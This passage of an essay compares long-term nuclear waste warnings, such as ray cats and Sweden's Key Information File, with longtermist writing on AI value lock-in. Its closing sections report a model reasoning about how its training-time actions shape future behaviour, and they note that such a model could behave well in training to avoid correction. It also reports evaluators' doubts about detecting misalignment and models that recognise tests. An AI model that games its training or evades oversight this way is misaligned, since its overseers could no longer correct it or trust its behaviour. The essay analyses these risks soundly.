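The biology is also harder than it sounds. Fabbri and Bastide's example of a suitable trait was xeroderma pigmentosum, an inherited defect in DNA repair that leaves the skin spotted after exposure to ultraviolet light, so a cat with this condition would react to sunshine. Even a perfect ray cat living above a repository would look normal until a leak or a drill brought waste to the surface, because hundreds of metres of rock absorb the radiation. People might keep these cats for thousands of years without seeing one change. Unless somebody kept a radioactive source to test the animals,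 nobody would notice if the trait had disappeared.

Fabbri and Bastide did want early tests, and suggested offering people near nuclear power stations a variety of living detectors, including house plants. They expected stories to arise once people saw that the detectors worked. They also designed back-up signs for anyone who stumbled on the waste, including a picture of an eye breaking apart and sounds that grow louder as an intruder gets closer. But they doubted that any of this would be enough, and ended by asking whether people might take the whole warning for fiction.

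For thirty years hardly anyone outside semiotics paid attention. Then in 2014 the design podcast *99% Invisible* told the story and commissioned the musician Emperor X to write a song catchy enough to last 10,000 years. A short documentary followed in 2015, and a biology lab in Montreal, Bricobio, started a project to engineer the cats, beginning with bacteria and worms. Nobody has made a ray cat yet, but the Nuclear Energy Agency concluded in 2019 that Fabbri and Bastide had achieved their goal because they had drawn attention to the problem.

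That seems fair, but the revival is also a small example of how a message changes when people rediscover it. People who retold the idea kept the cat, often credited it to the wrong people, and mostly left out the advice to forget where the waste is. This happened within about thirty years, even though the original text was available throughout.

### Sweden's Key Information File

Sweden has tried something closer to Garfield's open version of the relay. Its spent fuel will go into a repository at Forsmark. Construction has been under way since 2025, according to a UK advisory committee's account in nuclear-news' *UK’s Committee on Radioactive Waste Management (CoRWM) visit to Sweden’s radioactive waste* (2026). The country's nuclear power companies own SKB, which is responsible for the work.

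A repository generates tens of thousands of documents, far too many for most people to use. SKB's *Preservation of information* describes two ways of condensing them. A Set of Essential Records contains the most important technical documents for future experts and decision-makers. A Key Information File is a very short introduction for the public, covering where the repository is, how it works and why it exists.

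Thomas Keating and Anna Storm of Linköping University wrote the file for Forsmark as part of a research project. Keating's *How to communicate over 100 millenia?* dates the project from April 2021 to September 2024. Linköping University (2025) describes the file as a 42-page booklet with a yellow cover, so far available only in English. Its three parts are a summary, the critical information, and instructions for the future. Professional illustrators worked on it, and the cover has a coded message for readers to solve.

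The researchers call their method SHIRE, for "share, imagine, renew". They ask readers to pass the file on, work out how to keep it understandable, and update it and move it to new storage media when necessary. They also suggest teaching the subject in schools and making up stories about it. Sebeok's plan used folklore too, but these stories are meant to spread the truth, and any reader can take part.

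Fabbri and Bastide's worry about fiction applies to playfulness too, since a reader in a few thousand years could mistake an illustrated booklet with a secret code for a game. The researchers gathered opinions from experts and the public, young and old, over three years. Those opinions can help show what people like now, but they are weak evidence about whether later generations will update the file.

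Giving the location openly also goes against Fabbri and Bastide's advice. But the danger they feared seems fairly small for a sealed repository, because anyone who wanted the waste as a weapon would need a large, very visible mining operation to reach it.

The researchers propose an update every ten years, which would mean 1,000 updates in 10,000 years. If every update had to succeed, even a 99.9 per cent success rate for each would give the relay only a 37 per cent chance of lasting. But the relay can survive a missed update, because people can still read the previous edition. If an edition stays readable for 250 years, the relay breaks only when 25 updates in a row fail. Even if each update had only a 50 per cent chance of happening, independently of the rest, the chance that a given run of 25 would all fail would be about one in 33 million.

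Unfortunately, the updates aren't independent. An office that updates the file in 2035 will probably do it again in 2045, but if none does it in 2035, there may be none to do it in 2045 either. The frequent schedule is therefore very robust if someone is responsible for the updates, but nearly worthless otherwise.

Nobody is currently responsible for updating the file. Linköping University reports that SKB paid for research on it and is willing to contribute in some form, but has made clear that it has no formal responsibility for the updates. Keating thinks one reason is that SKB isn't supposed to exist after it completes the repository. Very few people in the nuclear industry work on preserving this kind of memory, and in several cases the work stopped when somebody retired or died. Since these failures happened within a single career, a 99 per cent chance of success at each hand-off looks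 optimistic.

The researchers intend the Swedish National Archives to keep the file. A copy printed on ceramic tablets will also go into Memory of Mankind, an archive in an Austrian salt mine. The tablets could help people rediscover the warning after a long gap, but the text on them will remain as it was in 2025, in the English of that time. Somebody would also have to find the tablets in Austria and connect them with a site in Sweden.

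Swedish regulation provides part of a solution. Reactor owners must submit a research programme every three years, which SKB prepares for them. SSM's *Granskning och utvärdering av Fud-program 2025* (2026), a review by the country's radiation safety authority, cites a condition set by the government in December 2023 that the programme must continue to report the industry's plans for preserving information, so somebody has to return to the subject regularly. However, reporting on plans is a much weaker duty than updating a file, and it depends on there being reactor owners. SKB also began work in autumn 2025 on a set of essential records for a different repository, the one for short-lived waste.

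The state is the obvious candidate for the longer term. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, KVA (2025), said in its comments on the same programme that the state should have final responsibility for a repository once it is sealed. But SKB doesn't expect to seal the Forsmark repository until towards the end of the century, so about seven of the ten-yearly updates, starting in 2035, would fall due before then.

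## How longtermist and AI writers use the case

Nobody has yet agreed to keep Sweden's file up to date for readers thousands of years from now. Longtermism is the view that the far future matters greatly for what we should do now. A few longtermist writers cite nuclear waste, usually in a single sentence. The most detailed work on making values last starts from AI rather than nuclear waste, though its problem is much the same as Sebeok's.

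### Waste as evidence of a duty

The philosopher William MacAskill, who wrote *What We Owe the Future* (2022), often begins with a hiker who drops glass on a trail. Someone will eventually cut themselves on it, and MacAskill argues that the harm matters just as much in a thousand years as it would next week. In a 2022 NPR interview, *How can we help humans thrive trillions of years from now?*, he gave buried nuclear waste as an example of people already planning tens of thousands of years ahead. The blogger Scott Alexander also cited waste repositories in *Book Review*, his review of MacAskill's book, alongside planting trees and fighting climate change, to show that most of us already accept duties to people who haven't been born.

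The example does support that much. Regulators required protection for people living 10,000 years from now, and Finland's regulator and its experts put more than 250 person-years into checking one site. But longtermists usually want to show more than this.

A repository holds waste that we made ourselves. Alexander asks whether our intuitions would change if somebody else had dropped the glass, and many people's probably would. MacAskill also wants people to prevent pandemics they didn't cause and to make the future better than it would otherwise be. Someone could accept a strict duty to clean up their own waste and still reject a general duty to improve the far future.

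The longtermist argument also depends on how many future people there could be. Alexander cites MacAskill's figure of 50 quadrillion, which assumes that humanity keeps its present size for another 500 million years. Nuclear regulators never needed such a number, because their rules would make just as much sense if only a few thousand people ever lived near the site. The rules therefore can't show that the interests of future people should outweigh most present concerns.

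Waste planners know unusually well what harm they might cause and how to reduce it. Social changes are much harder to predict. MacAskill's main example of a lasting moral improvement is the abolition of slavery. Alexander agrees that campaigners ended slavery sooner, but isn't sure slavery would have lasted until today without them.

In Scientific American's *The mind-bending challenge of warning future humans about nuclear waste*, the anthropologist Vincent Ialenti calls repository programmes "civilizational experiments in long-term responsibility". He thinks that people working on climate adaptation and biodiversity could borrow the programmes' planning methods. Ialenti spent 32 months doing fieldwork in Finland among the people who assess Onkalo's safety, and later worked on nuclear waste at the US Department of Energy.

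Nobody now alive will see how a repository turns out, so Ialenti could observe only how organisations plan. They are cautious about relying on memory. Canada's Nuclear Waste Management Organization assumed in 2017 that records, markers and social memory would prevent inadvertent intrusion for at least 300 years, and it doesn't rely on them beyond that. Planners also have to satisfy people alive today. The Canadian programme spent 14 years looking for a site and guaranteed volunteer communities the right to withdraw at any stage. Some of the care that goes into a repository may therefore be for the people who live near it now rather than for people in the year 12,000.

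Ialenti mentions AI only briefly in his essay. He lists runaway superintelligence among the threats to the institutions that keep records, and says that the beings who dig up a repository may be "human or otherwise". Schreiber (2025), in *Highly radioactive nuclear waste*, quotes Keating as saying that the eventual reader of the Swedish file he co-wrote might be an advanced artificial intelligence.

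An AI might have little trouble reading old Swedish or English, but a radiation warning is written for readers whose bodies radiation can harm. The robotic mining machines that WIPP's Futures Panel imagined could have understood every word and still had no reason to stop. The warning would work only if the AI cared about the people living nearby, and a booklet can't make an AI care about them.

### Keeping the reader as well as the text

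Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that people will become able to do something like ensuring that a future AI cares. By artificial general intelligence (AGI), they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. Lock-in is a state in which particular values or institutions persist for a very long time and can hardly be changed. More precisely, they count an important feature of the future as locked in when the range of likely long-run outcomes shrinks a great deal, which includes cases where rulers could change course but almost certainly won't.

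They are arguing that lock-in will be feasible, and mostly leave open whether it is likely or desirable. Their argument starts with storage. Suppose, as an illustration, that a text of a million bits (roughly a 42-page booklet without its pictures) sits on hardware where each bit has a one-in-a-million chance $p$ of flipping on any day. After 10,000 years without repairs, it would be noise. Now suppose that a computer stores every bit five times and resets all five copies each day to whatever the majority shows. It loses a bit only if at least three of the five flip on the same day:

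$$P(\text{bit lost in a day}) \approx \binom{5}{3}p^3 = 10p^3 = 10^{-17}$$

Over a million bits and 3.65 million days, the chance of any error is about 1 in 27,000. The method is the same as having keepers compare their copies at each renewal, except that a machine does it daily. The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, but a meteor that hit the computer would destroy them all at once. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge this, so they would also keep copies around the world.

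Preserving a text perfectly doesn't help if nobody knows how to apply it. Nobody can find out what the Bible's writers would have thought about a technology they had never heard of, because they didn't record enough of their views. Finnveden and colleagues therefore propose storing a mind along with the text, which could be a digital emulation of a human brain or an AI that had discussed the founders' aims with them at length, including the awkward cases. When a difficult question came up, the institution would start a fresh copy of this mind, explain the situation and ask for a ruling.

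The AI systems doing the everyday work would have to keep learning, which might change their values. The institution could often reset them to a state it had already tested, and have less exposed systems supervise them. For important decisions, it could brief several copies of the original judge, giving each the evidence in a different order, and check whether they agree.

All this assumes that somebody can solve what researchers call the alignment problem, which is how to build an AI that pursues the intended goal. Finnveden and colleagues say nobody has solved it yet, but they expect an easier version to be enough. They reason that the AI would need only human-level ability, and that an institution with no serious rivals could take as long as it liked to inspect its systems before relying on them.

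The institution would also have to survive. The authors cite an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance this century of causing human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. If that risk stayed constant, the chance of surviving a million years would be only about 37 per cent. Their claim that an institution could last for millions of years therefore requires an AI civilisation to be much sturdier than ours. They argue that it would be, since it wouldn't need crops and could store enough energy to survive several years of darkened skies. An institution that already dominated the world could also assign an AI to watch every one of its human enemies.

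No state has ever come close to this kind of stability. Finnveden and colleagues list four reasons why and argue that each could disappear.

- Foreigners intervene. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years because Germany lost a war, but a world government would have no foreign enemies.
- Leaders age and die, and their successors want different things. AI systems wouldn't have to die. (This may matter less than it seems, because an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years.)
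- New technology changes which values spread, as the printing press did for Protestantism. That would stop once people had invented everything important, and might stop earlier if one coalition were strong enough.
- Soldiers and officials rebel, or stand aside while others do. AI systems that shared the regime's goals wouldn't.

Removing the known causes of instability may leave others in place. The authors acknowledge that they have no argument ruling out every source of drift in AI systems. They are more confident about storing values and protecting the institution than about keeping its AI systems faithful to those values.

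The preserved interpreter is the most useful part of the scheme for a repository. Sebeok had to assume that readers would have nobody to ask what the warning meant, but a driller could ask an AI keeper in whatever language people spoke by then. The keeper could also replace the 40 or 100 human hand-offs in Sebeok's relay.

But an AI keeper is a form of active control, because it needs electricity, spare parts and something to maintain it. After a collapse it would probably stop working, and Sweden's ceramic tablets would be more useful. Finnveden and colleagues would deal with collapse by making the institution powerful enough to prevent one, but world domination is wildly out of proportion to the task of warning drillers away from a few square kilometres. An AI keeper would be most useful in futures where civilisation carries on, but ordinary archives would survive in many of those too.

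The AI keeper's owner would also matter. *Nuclear Waste & Optimism* (2020), a short essay on the WIPP marker study, highlights one of the study's footnotes. According to the footnote, local governments tend to lose or destroy records of toxic material because land gains value when people forget the material is there. An owner with the same incentive could edit the AI.

### How a short period of control could become a long one

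MacAskill returned to the subject in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), which doesn't mention nuclear waste. He was answering the view that nothing we do now, short of causing or preventing extinction, will have lasting effects. He replies that the causes of history's turbulence may soon end. History could then settle into a lasting state, much as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always comes to rest.

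Some of his mechanisms would give people more control over the future. People could set up the kind of AI institutions just described, live indefinitely, design successors who share their values, or alter their own minds so that their beliefs never change. Other mechanisms would reduce disruption. New technology might stop bringing surprises, or one group might come to hold most of the world's power. Defence might also become so much easier than attack that nobody could seize territory, and then whoever first settled a star system might keep it for good.

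The people in power wouldn't need all of this at once. MacAskill imagines a world government that can secure itself for 10 years and uses that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

A numerical example shows the difference from Sebeok's relay. Ten of these doubling periods last 10,230 years. If the government has a 10 per cent chance of losing control in each period, its chance of lasting through all ten is 35 per cent, and this falls towards zero as more periods follow. If the government gets better at keeping control, so that the risk halves with every period, its chance of lasting through all ten is about 81 per cent and stays there however many periods follow. The ten-year plan for the Swedish file has no comparable way of reducing the risk, since completing one update does little to secure the next.

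These risks are invented, and the result depends entirely on whether the real ones fall. MacAskill argues that they would, because rulers have usually tried to entrench themselves and will soon have far better tools for doing so. That makes attempts at lock-in likely, but it's weaker evidence that they would succeed, because rulers who keep extending their control also have more and more to manage.

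### Would the values really stay the same?

The economist Robin Hanson challenged the idea of value lock-in in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a response to MacAskill's 2022 book. MacAskill had argued that AI systems could be immortal because people can copy software exactly. Hanson replied that immortality doesn't produce stable values. Cities, clubs and nations can last indefinitely, but their values change a great deal. Software can last indefinitely too, but programmers know that it rots. Lock-in would therefore need a single power that somehow keeps its values fixed and also takes over the world. Hanson thought the only scenario offered for this was one AI rapidly outgrowing everybody else, which he considered unlikely.

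*AGI and Lock-in* has a reasonable answer on stability. An AI institution could restart its original judge as often as needed to ask whether the institution had drifted, which a nation can't do with its founders. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. The paper also describes routes to dominance that don't depend on one runaway AI, such as an agreement among most of the world's powers. It accepts Hanson's further point that alien civilisations could eventually end any lock-in.

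A restarted judge would still have to learn about a world it had never seen, and whoever briefed it could influence the verdict. Briefing several copies in different ways would help to expose that influence, but not a mistake that every copy makes.

Suppose founders task an AI institution with keeping people safe from a repository, and its judges share a subtle flaw in how they reason about small risks. After 3,000 years, someone presents a calculation that the site is harmless. The calculation is wrong in a way that the flaw hides, so every judge accepts it. Fresh copies of the judges would have the same flaw and vote the same way, much as three inscriptions on the same granite would fail together.

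The most cautious reply in *AGI and Lock-in* is that an institution could refuse to consider dangerous arguments and, if necessary, halt progress in philosophy. Its values might then last even if they were incoherent. The authors hope that few institutions would do this. Refusing would also protect the institution's original mistakes along with its values, and whoever judges the arguments may not recognise the dangerous ones if their own reasoning is faulty. An institution that keeps examining its reasoning is more likely to find such flaws, but it has to accept that its values may change.

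### The evidence from current AI

The scheme needs AI systems whose values people can check, and recent evidence suggests that this is still difficult. Developers train language models partly by reinforcing some of their outputs, which makes similar outputs more likely later. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about this without any prompting. For example, it considered that a bad action might be reinforced and so make future models more likely to do the same. Researchers at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and related behaviour, noticed this reasoning while reading transcripts from routine tests.

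In these examples the model seemed to believe that it was protecting goals its developers wanted. A model with the right goals might well do this, but one with the wrong goals could use the same reasoning to behave well in training, avoid correction and pursue those goals afterwards. Højmark and Newman think the habit probably grew out of reasoning about tests and rewards during training, and they urge developers who find it to disclose it. The finding concerns occasional reasoning in one model, so it doesn't show that any AI has passed its values to a successor. It does make the testing in *AGI and Lock-in* look harder, because a system that understands how testers will use its answers can choose them accordingly.

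In its *Risk Report* (2026), the developer Anthropic tries to make a full argument that its models are safe enough. The report concludes that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, based partly on experience with earlier models and direct assessments. It also says this conclusion could be wrong, because models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and their capabilities or tendencies may change suddenly as they get larger.

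METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, examined this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one rather than because training had given them good values. They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. They called the review relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

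Reassurance of this kind gets weaker as models improve. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much more non-public data, again judged catastrophic risk to be low, this time the risk from AI that automates research. But METR thought it plausible that the models available in mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

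None of this refutes *AGI and Lock-in*, which assumes much better methods and plenty of time to develop them. But a guardian would have to stay faithful for thousands of years, and evaluators can't yet confirm that current models have the values their developers intended.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A nuclear warning gives readers a fact that is useful to them. A driller who shares none of the values of the people who buried the waste still has a good reason to stop if he wants to stay healthy, though Sandia was too generous in assuming that everyone who understood the warning would obey it. Readers can also check the warning by measuring the radiation. But to keep an old constitution or religion, they have to endorse it. No measurement can show whether they should, and they may have good reasons not to.

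The two cases also differ in how much harm a lasting mistake does. Radioactive waste becomes less dangerous over time, so a warning that outlives the danger does fairly little harm, whereas a cruel law that an AI institution keeps enforcing does as much harm in its ten-thousandth year as in its first.

Waste planners worry that people will forget the site, and every new generation is another chance for that to happen. Critics of lock-in have the opposite worry, that values will last too long. MacAskill suggests that moral progress may depend on new generations who grow up without their elders' convictions. If people could design their successors to agree with them, they might lose this source of progress.

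MacAskill still wants some things to last. In a passage from his book that Hanson quotes, he describes a "lock-in paradox", in which people may need to lock in a few institutions to stop somebody from locking in much worse values. Finnveden and colleagues similarly suggest an institution that resists every kind of change except a few that its founders endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. Hanson objects that a central power strong enough to protect this arrangement might itself freeze everyone's values.

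France leaves a decision open in a more modest way. Ialenti describes a 2016 law that requires Cigéo, the country's planned repository, to remain reversible for at least a century after operations begin, so that later citizens can remove the waste. Engineers can provide for that without knowing what those citizens will want, whereas the founders of a locked-in institution would have to decide in advance which changes of mind to allow.
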